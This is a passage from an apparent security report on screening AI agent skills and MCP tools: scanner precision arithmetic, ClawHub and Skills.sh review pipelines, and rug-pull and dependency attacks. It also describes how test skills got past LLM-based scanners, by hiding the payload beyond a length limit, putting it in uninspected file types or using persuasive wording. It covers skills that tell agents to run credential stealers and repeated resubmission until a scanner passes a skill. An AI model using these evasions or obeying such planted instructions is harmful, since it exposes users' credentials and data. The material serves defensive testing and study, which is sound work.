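Precision, the share of flagged tools that are malicious, follows from three rates. Suppose a registry has N tools and a base rate b, and its scanner has a miss rate m and a false alarm rate f. The registry then has Nb malicious tools, of which the scanner catches Nb(1 − m). It also has N(1 − b) harmless tools, of which the scanner wrongly flags N(1 − b)f. Dividing the correct warnings by all warnings gives

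precision = b(1 − m) / [b(1 − m) + (1 − b)f].

N cancels out, so a registry's size affects the number of warnings but not the share that are correct. Dividing correct warnings by false ones gives a version that is easier to interpret:

correct warnings / false warnings = [b / (1 − b)] × [(1 − m) / f].

The first factor is the ratio of malicious to harmless tools before the scan. The second is how much a warning multiplies that ratio, and it depends only on the scanner.

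In Hu and colleagues' tests of Trojan tools, six scanners combined missed 7.6% of the Trojans, averaged over 13 harmful behaviours, and wrongly flagged 65.6% of the harmless repositories. Cisco's MCP Scanner alone missed 63% and wrongly flagged 0.6%. The table applies these rates to 100,000 tools, first at the census's base rate and then at the rate in Koi's first audit. The results are calculated, not measured in any registry.

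| Base rate | Scanner | Malicious tools caught | Malicious tools missed | Harmless tools flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16% | All six combined | 148 | 12 | 65,500 | 0.2% |
| 0.16% | Cisco alone | 59 | 101 | 600 | 9% |
| 11.9% | All six combined | 11,000 | 900 | 57,800 | 16% |
| 11.9% | Cisco alone | 4,400 | 7,500 | 540 | 89% |

At the lower base rate, the registry has one malicious tool for every 624 harmless ones. A warning from the combined scanner multiplies this ratio by only 1.4, so the tools it flags include one malicious tool for about every 440 harmless ones. A warning from Cisco's scanner multiplies it by about 61, which gives one malicious tool for about every ten harmless ones. The same scanner's warnings are correct about 54% of the time at Snyk's share of 1.9%, and almost 90% of the time at Koi's higher share.

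By the same formula, at a base rate of 0.16%, even a scanner that misses nothing can wrongly flag no more than about 0.16% of harmless tools if half its warnings are to be correct. A small test can't establish such a low rate. Snyk reports that its critical-level detectors flagged none of the 100 most popular skills on Skills.sh, but a scanner with a true false alarm rate of 3% would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of 100 harmless tools. In a registry of 100,000 tools, that scanner would produce about 3,000 false alarms, and at most about 5% of its warnings would be correct.

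Some detectors do seem to have a low enough false alarm rate in use. In its registry scan of 150,108 skills, MalSkills flagged 220 that reviewers did not confirm as malicious. Malicious skills are rare enough that nearly all of those scanned must be harmless, so this implies a false alarm rate of about 0.15%, though Wang and colleagues say they cannot calculate the rate without knowing how many unflagged skills are harmless. The 5% rate from the laboratory test, which used popular skills, would have meant about 7,500 false alarms. Popular skills may do more that looks suspicious than the average listing, so a registry that wants to predict its workload should measure false alarms on a random sample of its own tools.

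### What the example assumes

The averages give each of the 13 behaviours equal weight, but real attackers use some more than others. If all 160 malicious tools downloaded an outside program, Cisco's scanner would catch about 128 of them and its precision would rise to about 17%. It would catch none if they all inserted false records into an agent's memory.

Hu and colleagues also counted false alarms by repository, treating a whole repository as flagged if it drew at least one warning. Their 1,147 harmless repositories contained 4,846 tools. If each warning concerned only one tool, the false alarm rate per tool would be about 15.5% for the combined scanner and 0.14% for Cisco's, and precision at the lower base rate would be about 0.9% and 29%, respectively. But counting by tool would probably raise the miss rates too, because some warnings about Trojans concerned legitimate code elsewhere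 in the repository.

The error rates come from MCP tools written in Python, but both base rates come from skills. Malicious skills often rely on written instructions, which Hu and colleagues' test did not cover. The test also used artificial Trojans. The example is therefore more useful for showing how strongly precision depends on the base rate than for predicting results for a particular registry.

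### Why accuracy is misleading

Most of the items in Hu and colleagues' test were malicious, so flagging everything would have been more accurate than using any of the scanners. In a registry with a base rate of 0.16%, a program that flags nothing would be 99.84% accurate. VirusTotal had the lowest accuracy in the test, at 30.7%, because it missed nearly every malicious tool. In this registry its accuracy would be about 99.8%, while the combined scanner's would fall from 81.4% to about 34%. The ranking reverses even though each scanner makes the same kinds of mistake in both settings, so a registry can't use a published accuracy figure to choose between them. It needs each scanner's miss rate and false alarm rate, and an estimate of its own base rate.

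### Setting the alarm threshold

Many scanners score each tool and flag it if the score exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more malicious tools but also flags more harmless ones. Combining scanners so that any one can raise an alarm has a similar effect.

Etteib and colleagues calibrated three thresholds for their detector. One gave the best balance between precision and the share of malicious skills caught, another kept false alarms to 5% or less, and the strictest allowed no false alarms on the calibration data. They used the strictest on the marketplaces because people would have to review every alarm. Their reviewers examined 359 flagged skills. At a 5% false alarm rate, they would have had about 6,700 harmless skills to examine.

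Suppose two people each spend 15 minutes on every flagged tool and recognise every malicious one. The review load for the 100,000 tools at the lower base rate would then be as follows.

| Method of choosing tools to review | Tools reviewed | Reviewer hours | Hours per malicious tool found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco alone | 670 | 330 | 6 |
| All six combined | 65,700 | 32,800 | 220 |
| No scanner, every tool reviewed | 100,000 | 50,000 | 310 |

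At 1,600 working hours a year, one person would need about 20 years to review the combined scanner's warnings and between two and three months to review Cisco's. Reviewers using the combined scanner would find 89 more malicious tools, with about 370 extra hours of review for each. That could still be worthwhile if one of those tools would have stolen credentials from thousands of users, but the money for the extra review might prevent more harm if the registry spent it on a better scanner.

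New submissions add to this backlog. Snyk found that daily submissions of skills rose from under 50 in mid-January 2026 to over 500 by early February. Of 500 submissions a day, Cisco's scanner would flag three or four, while the combined scanner would flag about 330, enough to occupy about 20 reviewers for eight hours every day.

The review times are optimistic in that reviewers may not reach a verdict. Etteib and colleagues' reviewers could not agree on a third of the flagged skills they examined, so a registry also needs a rule for unresolved cases. Hiding these tools penalizes some honest publishers, but leaving them available puts users at risk.

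### Blocking, warning and human review

A registry can block flagged tools automatically, leave them available with a warning, or hold them for a person to examine. Automatic blocking is immediate and costs little to run, but false alarms block honest publishers' tools. With Cisco's scanner at the lower base rate, the registry would reject about ten harmless tools for every malicious one. With the combined scanner, it would reject about two thirds of the tools it lists. Automatic blocking makes more sense for evidence that harmless tools rarely produce, such as a match with known malware.

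An immediate rejection also gives attackers feedback for revising their tool. A registry can make this harder by limiting repeated submissions and not revealing which rule a tool broke. These measures would also make it harder for honest publishers to correct mistakes, so the registry would need an appeals process.

Warnings leave the decision to users, who usually know less about the tool than the registry does. If the registry displayed the combined scanner's results, users would see about 440 false warnings for each correct one and would soon have good reason to ignore them. Publishers may also encourage users to discount warnings. The security notes for *Scientific Agent Skills* include advice to check a finding against the skill before acting on it. This is reasonable for that library, but a malicious publisher could give the same advice. A warning is more useful if it describes a specific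 fact that the user can judge, for example that a calculator sends data to an outside address.

A warning that is probably false but too serious to ignore is best sent to a human reviewer. This works only if the queue is short enough for reviewers to read each case properly. The registry also has to decide whether tools stay available while they await review. Leaving them up exposes users to the malicious ones, while withholding them for a long time affects honest publishers much as blocking would.

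A registry could shorten the queue by running a second automatic check on the flagged tools. SkillDetonate caught 88% of real malicious skills in their original form and wrongly flagged 2% of its set of harmless skills. If a sandbox with the same rates checked the roughly 670 tools that Cisco's scanner flags, about 52 malicious and 12 harmless tools would remain flagged, a precision of about 81%.

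That calculation assumes that the sandbox clears these harmless tools as often as any others, which is unlikely because the first scanner has selected the ones that look dangerous. In Liu and colleagues' census, the sandbox flagged about 15% of the candidates that the team never confirmed as malicious (605 of 4,130). At that rate, about 89 harmless tools would remain alongside the 52 malicious ones, for a precision of about 37%. Reviewers could examine all of them in about 70 hours. But each stage misses some malicious tools, and together the two would let through about 108 of the 160.

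## Testing the screening used by public marketplaces

The skill registries ClawHub and Skills.sh both run several scanners on the skills they list. Outside researchers have tested both registries' screening, mostly by trying to get malicious skills through it.

### How the two marketplaces screen skills

In February 2026, after Koi's first audit found hundreds of malicious skills on its ClawHub registry, the OpenClaw project began checking every published skill with VirusTotal. ClawHub packs each skill's files into an archive and looks up the archive's hash in VirusTotal's database. If the database has no AI verdict for that archive, ClawHub uploads it for a new scan.

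The new scan includes Code Insight, which uses a language model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, to summarise what the skill does from a security perspective (VirusTotal, 2026). The model reads SKILL.md and any scripts or other files that the skill refers to. Under the February rules, ClawHub automatically approved skills that Code Insight rated benign, left those rated suspicious available with a warning, and blocked downloads of those rated malicious. It also rescanned all active skills every day.

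By June, OpenClaw had a longer process. Each new version went through static analysis, VirusTotal and SkillSpector, an NVIDIA scanner that looks for hidden instructions, excessive permissions and code that doesn't match the stated purpose. In the last step, which OpenClaw calls ClawScan, an AI agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.5 received all the results, along with information about the publisher, and gave a final verdict of clean, suspicious or malicious. SkillSpector's findings could not block a skill by themselves.

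A language model therefore makes the decision. ClawScan "does not execute the skill or run runtime probes", according to ClawHub's *Jason's OpenClaw Security Scanner* (2026), an audit page for one listed skill. People become involved mainly when something goes wrong. Users can report a listing, and OpenClaw may hide it while it investigates and restore it if the alarm was false.

OpenClaw's *Security Audits* explains the labels that users see. Pass means the audit found no visible issue above low risk. Review means the user should read the findings first, Warn means there is a serious concern, and Malicious means "Do not install." Pending means the audit has not finished, and Error means it could not finish. A separate risk level shows how much power a skill has, so a legitimate skill that publishes posts may be labelled Review with medium risk.

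ClawHub has changed its scanners several times. According to OpenClaw's documentation, its audit pages now combine SkillSpector, Tencent's A.I.G and ClawScan's own analysis. An earlier version of that document also listed VirusTotal. Any test of ClawHub's screening therefore applies only to the scanners in use at the time.

Skills.sh, run by the web-hosting company Vercel, relies on scanners from the security companies Gen, Socket and Snyk. *The sorry state of skill distribution*, by the security consultancy Trail of Bits, describes how these scanners check whole code repositories, which can contain any type of file. ClawHub accepts only approved file types. Trail of Bits does not say whether a bad result on Skills.sh blocks a skill or only labels it. But Holzbauer and colleagues found many flagged skills still listed there, so a warning evidently doesn't always lead to removal.

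### How often ClawHub's scanners agree

In *ClawHub Security Signals*, Koc, Erichsen and colleagues compared three of ClawHub's scanners on 67,453 skills, using the latest public version of each as of 31 May 2026. The researchers work for the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, so they were studying their own system. They expected the scanners to flag many of the same skills.

SkillSpector flagged 48.7% of the skills, VirusTotal 7.7% and static analysis 6.6%. At least one scanner flagged 35,600 skills, but all three flagged only 468 (0.69% of the total). Of the flagged skills, 81.9% had a flag from just one scanner.

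To compare two scanners, Koc and colleagues divided the number of skills that both flagged by the number that either flagged:

overlap = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

where A and B are the sets of skills that each scanner flagged. The highest overlap for any pair was 10.4%. However, a scanner that flags half the registry can't have a large overlap with one that flags a fifteenth of it. The last column of the table gives the overlap each pair would have if the scanner with more flags had caught everything the other one did.

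| Pair of scanners | Skills flagged by both | Overlap | Highest possible overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static analysis and SkillSpector | 3,511 | 10.4% | 13.5% |
| VirusTotal and SkillSpector | 3,286 | 9.4% | 15.9% |
| VirusTotal and static analysis | 586 | 6.5% | 84.9% |

SkillSpector and static analysis agree better than the 10.4% figure suggests, since SkillSpector flagged 79% of the skills that static analysis flagged. VirusTotal and static analysis flagged similar numbers of skills, so they could have agreed on most of them, but they rarely did. The 81.9% figure is also mostly due to SkillSpector, which accounts for 91% of the skills that only one scanner flagged.

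Koc and colleagues also calculated Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if two scanners agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 if they always agree. It was between 0.045 and 0.082 for the three pairs of scanners. Unequal numbers of flags limit how high kappa can be too, but they don't easily explain the low value (0.054) for VirusTotal and static analysis.

A much smaller comparison by ramimac.me found a similar lack of agreement among eight skill scanners running without language models. The five skills that each scanner flagged most strongly added up to 35 different skills, none of them malicious. Five of the eight scanners caught a skill from a known malicious campaign.

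### Different scanners, different evidence

The three scanners disagree partly because they examine different things. For example, SkillSpector may flag a skill that reads private email and posts a summary elsewhere, while VirusTotal finds no known malware in it.

In its final verdicts, ClawScan rated 41,743 skills clean, 25,504 suspicious and 206 malicious. SkillSpector had flagged 75.3% of the suspicious skills but only 6.8% of the malicious ones, while VirusTotal had flagged 72.8% of the malicious ones. Koc and colleagues consider this reversal the strongest argument in the data for combining scanners.

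But most of it comes from missing results. The dataset has no SkillSpector result for 192 of the 206 malicious skills, and SkillSpector flagged the other 14. The 6.8% is therefore almost useless as a measure of how well SkillSpector detects malicious skills. A better argument for combining evidence is that ClawScan judged 50 skills malicious that none of the three scanners had flagged. It based those verdicts on the skill's origin, its metadata and the registry's moderation records.

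The dataset cannot give a miss rate for any scanner because its verdicts are unconfirmed. GPT-5.5 produced 99.6% of them, and if it cleared a malicious skill, the dataset lists that skill as clean. Koc and colleagues call the verdicts a "silver standard" and explicitly avoid estimating how common malicious skills are, so the 206 should not be compared with counts of skills that people confirmed as malicious. People had independently verified some skills in the collection as malicious, but this release omits those labels. SkillSpector also uses a language model, so its agreement with ClawScan may partly reflect tendencies that the two models share.

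ClawHub's malicious category also covers more than tools that harm their users. It includes a browser automation skill that openly promotes bypassing websites' bot checks. ClawHub has good reason to refuse such a skill, but the skill may not harm the person who installs it.

Low overlap also doesn't show that the scanners catch what the others miss, because it describes only the skills they flagged. A malicious skill that all three missed would look the same in the data as a harmless one. Finding such misses requires testing the scanners on skills already known to be malicious or harmless.

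### Four skills that passed

In June 2026, Trail of Bits reported testing marketplace screening with four openly malicious skills. Its researchers aimed one at ClawHub and three at Cisco's Skill Scanner and the scanners on Skills.sh. They devised and built three of the four in less than an hour total, and the other took a few hours of trial and error.

The skill for ClawHub placed its malicious part beyond the point where ClawHub's own scanner cut the file short. VirusTotal's model also passed the skill, and Trail of Bits could only guess that the model had become confused. A length limit keeps costs down, but a scanner should not give a clean result for a file it has only partly scanned.

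Two other skills put the harmful part in file types that the scanners did not inspect properly. Cisco's scanner ignored hidden files, focused on files named in SKILL.md, and treated several formats as opaque. One skill passed the scanners on Skills.sh and both the static and language-model checks in Cisco's scanner. The other reliably passed pattern-based checks but only sometimes passed language-model checks, so a count of four successes slightly overstates how dependable the attacks were.

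The last skill relied on persuasion. It changed where a developer's computer gets software packages and presented this as a normal company setting. Cisco's scanner, using Claude Sonnet 4.6, detected the change but rated it low risk and labeled the skill safe. It warned that someone might later take over the new source, but not that the source could be malicious from the start. A company could legitimately make the same change on its own computers, but the skill offered no way to check that it was running on one of them.

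These results prove that the gaps existed, but they don't give a miss rate, because Trail of Bits chose the attacks after inspecting the scanners' source code and doesn't report how many attempts failed. The short time it took is more useful, because it shows how little effort a capable attacker needed to get past the screening.

### Malicious skills that stayed on ClawHub

Between February and May 2026, while VirusTotal and ClawScan were ClawHub's main checks, Unit 42 found five malicious skills that other people had published and that users could still download. After Unit 42 reported the skills, OpenClaw deleted all five and banned the publishers' accounts.

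Two of the skills posed as assistants for financial traders and led to software that steals data from Macs. Both used a false installation requirement, much like the one in more than 300 skills that Koi had reported months earlier. ClawHub had given one a Pass and had no verdict on the other. The attacker had changed the malware and the server behind it, so a search for known files and addresses would miss them, but the text used to lure users still followed the old pattern.

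Another skill contained a file so large that many scanners skip it. Trail of Bits found the same kind of weakness in ClawHub's own scanner. The security company JFrog had publicly disclosed the skill in March, but users could still download it from ClawHub about two months later, in mid-May. VirusTotal rated it clean. Unit 42 writes that the ClawScan audit was still in review, but its picture of the audit page shows a Pass.

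The last two skills contained no conventional malware. One offered advice on financial products but directed users to links that could earn its publisher a commission, and the publisher could change the recommended products after installation. The other made agents pool cryptocurrency in a scheme that let its operator buy a new token before them at the lowest price. Malware signatures are of little use against either, so a reviewer has to understand who benefits from the skill and whether users know.

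Five skills are too few for estimating a miss rate, and Unit 42 doesn't say how many it examined. Its parent company, Palo Alto Networks, also sells protection against such threats. But these cases complement the Trail of Bits test because real attackers published the skills, some of which used methods that were already public.

### Legitimate skills that look alarming

A scanner could catch more of these skills by treating unusual code as suspicious even when it comes with an explanation, but it might then also flag legitimate skills. Trail of Bits found an example in Anthropic's official skills for Word, Excel and PowerPoint files. Each contains a script that loads extra compiled code into another program, a technique that malware also uses. According to the script's documentation, this lets the office software LibreOffice run in sandboxes that block a feature it needs. Trail of Bits thinks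 this explanation is probably true but finds it hard to imagine a more suspicious action.

Cisco's scanner handled these skills fairly well. A pattern rule rated the code a medium risk, and the language model rated it low after reading the explanation. But the scanner also let the malicious skill through because the model accepted its explanation. If Cisco set the model to ignore explanations, it would probably flag both. To tell them apart, a reviewer needs evidence that the publisher can't simply write into the skill, such as who published it or what happens when it runs.

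The Office script may also be vulnerable without being malicious. If an attacker could place a harmful file in the sandbox beforehand, the script might load it instead of the intended file. A medium rating could therefore be right about the danger even though Anthropic meant no harm.

Skills from trusted publishers also get warnings on ClawHub. Koc and colleagues describe a skill for controlling a television, written by a known OpenClaw maintainer, that ClawScan labelled suspicious. It works as advertised, but it also accepts commands without clear access control, through channels its description barely mentions. They see no malice but consider the label justified because the disclosure is poor. A registry that blocked every skill labelled suspicious would have removed it, along with more than a third of the skills in the dataset.

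### An attacker who can query the scanner

The persuasive skill took several hours because Trail of Bits had to find wording that worked. A scanner that anyone can run makes this search much easier. An attacker can scan a version, read the verdict and revise the skill until it passes, and only then publish it.

Suppose each new version has a chance q of passing, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n versions passes is

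1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

A scanner that catches 90% of versions (q = 0.1) protects the defender less than that rate suggests, because the attacker needs only one version to pass. If attempts were independent, the attacker would have about a 52% chance of success after seven versions and 90% after 22. Real attempts are not independent. A scanner may catch every version of one idea, so that extra attempts are useless, but its findings can also show the attacker what to change and make further attempts more likely to succeed.

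Registries can limit repeated submissions, but this doesn't help if attackers can test elsewhere. Cisco's scanner is open source, and OpenClaw released its own system in July. OpenClaw's *ClawScan* (2026) offers a ready-made configuration that matches what ClawHub runs in production. Anyone with access to the required models can now use it to test a skill privately and submit only the final version to ClawHub.

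Publishing the scanner is still reasonable because it lets researchers reproduce a missed detection, propose a change and check whether it works. Secrecy would also protect less than it appears to, because a patient attacker could learn from the verdicts and findings that ClawHub publishes. A registry can keep some advantage over attackers by adding checks that outsiders can't run in advance, such as a sandbox with private test conditions or a review of the publisher's other uploads. It should also assume that a determined attacker has already tested a submission against every public check.

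### One layer or no basis for trust

When OpenClaw introduced VirusTotal scanning, it called it "one layer" and warned that a clean scan doesn't mean a skill is safe. Trail of Bits goes further, arguing that no amount of scanning can reliably detect malicious skills. It advises organisations not to use ClawHub, Skills.sh or similar marketplaces for agents that handle sensitive work, and recommends curated collections, including its own.

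Both accept that scanners miss things, but they differ over how much a user may conclude from a pass. OpenClaw's current documentation describes a Pass as "reassuring" but tells users to still apply their own judgement. Its February rules went further in practice because a benign verdict was enough for automatic approval, which left users who ignored the warning with no other layer of protection.

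The benefit of layered screening depends on whether the layers miss different skills. Two scanners that each miss 20% of malicious skills will together miss only 4% if their misses are independent, but still 20% if they miss the same skills. The skill that Trail of Bits aimed at ClawHub passed two scanners, and so did the oversized one that Unit 42 found, if its audit page reports ClawScan's result correctly. Adding scanners that read the same files under similar limits may therefore help less than it would if their misses were independent. A sandbox or a check on the publisher is more likely to catch what they miss.

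Developers have since addressed some of the gaps. Trail of Bits submitted changes to Cisco's scanner that add a strict mode, which rejects skills containing files the scanner can't examine. The changes also extend its full set of checks, previously limited to Python and Bash, to JavaScript and TypeScript. ClawHub now explicitly rejects compiled Python files because A.I.G cannot inspect them. This may add little protection, since ClawHub already refused binary files when Trail of Bits tested it, but refusing a file that nobody can inspect is safer than passing it.

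To help prevent content from going unread, ClawHub now also accepts receipts that list the files its judge inspected and tie the result to their hashes, and it rejects a result if that record is missing or inconsistent, according to OpenClaw. A receipt can show that the model opened a file, but not that it interpreted the file correctly or gave enough attention to the important part.

These changes do little about persuasion. Trail of Bits acknowledges that its own changes have no effect on the skill that used persuasion, because that skill follows the format rules perfectly. ClawScan mainly checks whether a skill's behaviour is disclosed and fits its stated purpose, and a dishonest publisher can write a purpose to fit the behaviour. Trail of Bits is therefore right that a pass should not be enough to trust an unknown publisher with sensitive access. Its claim that scanners don't work is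 too strong, though, because even an unreliable scanner can remove many carelessly made malicious skills before anyone installs them.

### How to test a scanner

A registry or company should start by recording what it is testing, including the scanner's version, settings, language model and limits on file size and time. Different scanners can give different verdicts on the same skill. In one example from OpenClaw's documentation, Cisco's scanner rated one of Trail of Bits' malicious skills safe, while SkillSpector flagged it for caution. Testers can run both scanners on their own machines to avoid exposing marketplace users to a malicious test skill.

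The test then needs fresh malicious samples. VirusTotal may return a stored verdict for a file it has seen before, so detecting an old sample may show only that it is in the database. Testers should write new skills, use fake credentials and servers they control, and confirm in a sandbox that the harmful behaviour works. A harmless skill, like the one in Constantin's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (2026), is safer to use, but the results are harder to interpret because a scanner that passes it has not necessarily made a mistake. Testers should also include known attacks and report those results separately. The lure that returned to ClawHub in May shows that a registry can't assume it will detect them.

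It also helps to test each malicious skill in both its original form and an altered form that does the same thing. Help Net Security's *Malicious AI agent skills can slip past the scanners* (2026) describes how Ji and colleagues did this with skills that at least one scanner had already flagged. If the scanner catches only the original, the alteration explains the miss. Testing only altered copies would not show whether the scanner could detect the original.

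Results should be separate for each harmful behaviour and for each place where it can sit, such as instructions, scripts or content that the skill downloads later. An overall miss rate of 20% could mean that a scanner misses one in five of everything, or that it catches all credential theft but never notices deleted files. Each group also has to be large enough. If a scanner catches all n samples of one kind, the highest miss rate m that is still plausible at the usual 95% level satisfies

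(1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05.

For 20 samples this gives about 14%, and for 60 samples about 5%. A perfect score on four or five skills is therefore very weak evidence. Near copies of one skill don't count as separate samples.

The harmless set should have two parts, scored separately. The first is a random sample from the registry. After removing any malicious skills from it, testers can use it to estimate how many false alarms the registry's reviewers will face. The second is a group of legitimate skills that look suspicious, such as password managers and the Office skills, to test whether the scanner can handle difficult cases. If the two were combined, the false alarm rate would depend on how many difficult cases the testers included.

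Incomplete scans need their own category, like SkillSentry's "unresolved" verdict. Testers should also check whether the registry lets users install skills with incomplete scans, because a malicious skill installed this way is just as dangerous as one that wrongly passed.

After this fixed test, a separate tester with the same information as an attacker should try to get malicious skills past the scanner. The organisation can set a limit, such as one working day or 50 attempts per behaviour, and record how many attempts each success took. It should keep these results separate from the ordinary miss rate because they measure how well the scanner resists repeated attempts to evade it. If two scanners both catch 95% of the fixed set, one that resists a day of attempts is better than one that fails within an hour.

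The organisation should repeat the test after every scanner update, including a change of language model, which made a large difference to MalSkills. ClawHub's maintainers already check accepted changes to their scanner against part of SkillTrustBench, a public test set, and keep dated results for comparison. A public set is convenient, but developers may gradually tune the scanner to it, and attackers can study it. Testers should therefore keep some samples private, add new ones in each round and retain every skill the scanner once missed, so that they notice if an update makes it miss one again.

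## Controlling what changes after a tool is approved

An approval covers the version of a tool that a reviewer examined, but most tools keep changing afterwards. A rug pull is a malicious change to a tool that users have already approved. *ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) defines it as a provider changing what the tool does, which data it reads or which permissions it needs, without triggering a new request for consent. The original verdict may have been correct, in which case a better scanner at the time would not have helped.

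An approved tool can change in four ways. An MCP server can send a different description the next time the client connects. A developer can publish a new version of a package or skill. A package the tool depends on can change while the tool's own version number stays the same. And a skill can point to a web page whose owner later replaces the content.

A tool's clean history is weak evidence that its next version is safe. Kan and colleagues cite two attacks on ordinary software. A maintainer of the compression library XZ Utils spent about two years building trust before adding a backdoor. The person who changes a tool may also not be the one who earned its users' trust. In the second attack, someone took over event-stream, a popular npm package, and added code that stole cryptocurrency.

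### New descriptions and new versions

The malicious server in the WhatsApp demonstration switched its description after installation. According to Bhatt and colleagues, clients typically don't fetch and check a tool's full definition again before each call, and they may ask for new approval only if the tool's name or version changes. A server's operator may not need to change the description at all. Bhatt and colleagues imagine a wallpaper tool whose provider changes its code to also upload financial documents, while keeping the same name and version number.

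The first malicious MCP server that researchers found in real use was an npm package called postmark-mcp, and its malicious code arrived in an ordinary update. According to The Hacker News (2025), the package copied the name of an official library that lets agents send emails through the service Postmark. Version 1.0.16, released on 17 September 2025, added a single line of code. The Stack's *Postmark MCP dupe was quietly sending emails to a third-party* explains that this line sent a hidden copy of every email to a server the developer owned.

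Koi discovered the theft after its monitoring software flagged a change in the package's behaviour. The copied emails could include password resets, invoices and confidential documents, and people were downloading the package about 1,500 times a week. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the first upload to 15 September, only two days before the malicious version. If that date is right, the package had very little history to examine, and users were probably relying more on Postmark's name than on the package's own record.

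An attacker on Skills.sh waited slightly longer. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* traces the attack to 2 July 2026, when the attacker copied the whole public repository of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, under a similar name. Skills.sh first showed installs of the copied skills on 5 July, when they were still identical to the real ones and one already had 2,264 installs. On 11 July, the attacker added a setup guide that instructed agents to download and run a program that stole credentials. The main skill files still described legitimate tasks, and an agent opened the guide only when it needed to install or start Paperclip.

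By the time Vercel and GitHub removed the skills on 2 August, the skills had more than 1.7 million recorded installs in total. This total may count the same person more than once, because Skills.sh doesn't count unique users and several of the skills refer to one another. Zenity Labs does not know how many people the attack affected.

The same attacker also published two malicious packages on PyPI, and other researchers reported one in under two hours and the other within an hour. The malicious skills, however, stayed available for three weeks and were among the most popular on their registry. According to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*, Zenity Labs also found hundreds of empty package names that it believes attackers are holding for later use. Scanners have nothing to detect in these packages while they are empty.

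### Dependencies and linked pages

Pinning means fixing a tool to the exact version that was reviewed, usually with a cryptographic hash. Pinning only the tool may still let its dependencies change. *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (Zorz, 2026) describes how James Lagermann of the security company Corelight found this problem on an administrator's computer in the company's lab. The configuration named one fixed release of an MCP server, and nobody edited it, but over five weeks the server ran with 15 different sets of dependencies. Of its 69 packages, 23 changed version, including a cryptography library and the MCP development kit.

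This happened because the program that started the server did not use the project's lock file, which lists the exact version and hash of every dependency. Whenever the program rebuilt the server's environment, it selected dependencies from PyPI again. Corelight then reviewed 35 MCP servers from two vendors' catalogues and its own lab, and found that the recommended installation of 23 would fetch dependencies from a public registry at every launch, installation or build.

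Zorz doesn't report that any of the changed packages were malicious, but attackers do target packages at this level. Stacklok's *Examining the impact of npm supply chain attacks on MCP* describes malicious versions of 18 npm packages in 2025, some of which the official MCP development kit for TypeScript used indirectly. A malicious release may be online for only minutes or hours, but a launcher that rebuilds during that time will install it.

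Linked pages are even easier to change, because the owner doesn't have to publish a new version of anything. In June 2026, the security company AIR demonstrated this with a skill for building web pages with Stitch, Google's design tool. According to The Hacker News (2026), the skill directed agents to install Stitch's software by following documentation at an outside address that AIR owned. At first the address led to Google's real documentation. After people had installed the skill, AIR replaced the page with instructions to download and run a script. The script only sent the user's email address to AIR.

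Every scanner that AIR tried had passed the skill. The scanners read only the submitted files, but following the link during the review would not have helped, because the page was still genuine then. In *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026), a developer who checked the traces on GitHub points out that, except for the wrong address, the skill's instructions were what an honest author would write for a new product.

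AIR says the skill reached about 26,000 agents. This figure and AIR's wider counts need caution because they are the company's own, and it was launching a managed marketplace for skills. SiliconANGLE reports that AIR found more than 17,800 public add-ons that took instructions from unverified outside sources. Sequoia Capital, an investor in AIR, says in *Partnering with Air* that 925 skills relied on dead links, and that AIR took control of about 134,000 agents by registering the addresses. Whatever the exact numbers, an honest developer can expose users by letting an address expire.

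### An experiment with unchecked updates

Kan and colleagues tested what happens in seven agent programs, including Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, when an approved tool receives a malicious update. The first version of the tool only tidied up text. The second did the same job, but its own code also performed one of three harmful acts: sending a file of fake credentials to a test server, placing an order through a test service, or overwriting a research note. The tool's name, description and inputs stayed the same.

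The researchers checked the first version with Cisco's MCP Scanner, using a language model to review the code. The agent programs don't include this check by default, so the researchers added it. They then installed the update through each program's normal mechanism without repeating the check. They planned 100 tasks for each of the 21 combinations of agent program and harmful act. The harm occurred in 2,098 of the 2,100 tasks, and the agent returned the correct text in 2,092.

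The paper's abstract gives lower success rates, 97.6% for the attack and 95.9% for the user's task. These match an average over 42 combinations, half of which used other language models. Some failures were unrelated to security. In tests with a different tool, for example, the agent sometimes passed badly formatted data, which stopped both the legitimate function and the harmful one.

A success rate near 100% mostly follows from the attack's design, because the harmful code runs whenever the agent uses the tool normally. The more informative result is that all seven programs let the new code run with the permissions users had given the old code. Some asked for confirmation of individual calls, but this step did not check the changed code. When the researchers submitted the malicious version first, their check stopped it in all 105 rounds of testing, so the same check could have caught the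 update if someone had run it again.

Kan and colleagues also tested an update that put harmful instructions in a tool's description without changing its code. This attack succeeded in only 20.2% of tasks on average, because it depended on the model making an extra call. With the same model, Claude Code made the extra call in 297 of 300 tasks and OpenCode made it in none. Rechecking descriptions is still worthwhile, but a client that checks only descriptions would miss the more reliable attack, which changes the code.

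### Fixing the reviewed version in place

Kan and colleagues conclude that permission should apply to the exact code that someone examined, not to the tool's name. An organisation can do much of this with four controls, each covering different changes.

| Control | Changed description | New version of the tool | Changed dependency | Replaced page | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash descriptions and code | Stops it | Stops it | Only if the hash covers dependencies | No | Every update waits for approval |
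| Lock dependencies | No | No | Stops it | No | Security fixes arrive late |
| Copy linked content locally | No | No | No | Stops it | Copies go out of date |
| Sign definitions | Stops changes by outsiders | Only if the definition changes | No | No | Publishers must protect keys, and clients must check signatures |

Before running a tool, the client compares the tool's hash with the one recorded at review and refuses to run it if they differ. For an MCP server, the client also needs to hash the descriptions and schemas it receives at each connection. These checks would have blocked the switched description in the WhatsApp demonstration and the extra line in postmark-mcp, provided the reviewer had approved the earlier version.

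The hash should cover every file in a skill's folder, because a hash of SKILL.md alone would have missed the setup guide in the Paperclip attack. For a package, it should cover the files that users install as well as the public source code. One of the attacker's two PyPI packages had harmless-looking source code on GitHub, but the version on PyPI contained a credential stealer. Hashing is still limited for a remote server, because the client can hash the text it receives but not the operator's code.

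A strict hash also stops harmless updates, including urgent repairs. Kan and colleagues tested whether a similarity score could let small, routine updates through automatically. They used a kind of hash that changes only slightly when a file changes slightly, and calculated the distance d between the old and new versions:

accept the update ⇔ d(old, new) < t,

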